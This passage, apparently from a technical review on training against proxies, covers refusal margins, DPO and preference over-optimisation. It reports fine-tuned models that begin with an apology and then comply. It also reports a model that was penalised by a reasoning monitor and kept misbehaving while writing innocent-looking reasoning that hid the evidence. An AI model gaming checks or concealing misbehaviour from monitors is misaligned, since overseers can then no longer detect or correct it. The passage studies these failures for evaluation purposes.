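Training against a proxy is a much stronger search than choosing among saved versions, because it can exploit errors in the proxy that no saved version happened to exploit. If a developer rewarded a large refusal margin on short openings, the model could learn to begin with an apology and then comply. The models that Tian and colleagues fine-tuned often did this without any such reward. Baker and colleagues, whose work Kaplan reviews, penalised a model whenever a second model, acting as a monitor, detected signs of misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The penalised model continued to misbehave but wrote innocent-looking reasoning, which removed the evidence the monitor relied on.

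The loss of value can take time to appear. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports runs of five epochs (passes through the data) that optimised a learned preference score. Win rates held up during the first epoch, but began to fall from the second with a smaller preference model and from the third with a larger one. Win rates kept rising when a control restored the balance each time one component of the score became dominant. A test after one epoch would have shown no problem. The over-optimisation described earlier also began only after a period in which both measures improved.

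Margins can become unreliable proxies especially easily, because DPO already optimises them on the training pairs, and test pairs from the same dataset are similar. It therefore makes sense to reserve one set of pairs that nobody uses for training or for choosing checkpoints. A developer who has trained against a margin, or repeatedly selected models by it, should repeat the graded-dose and held-out tests before using it to detect drift again.
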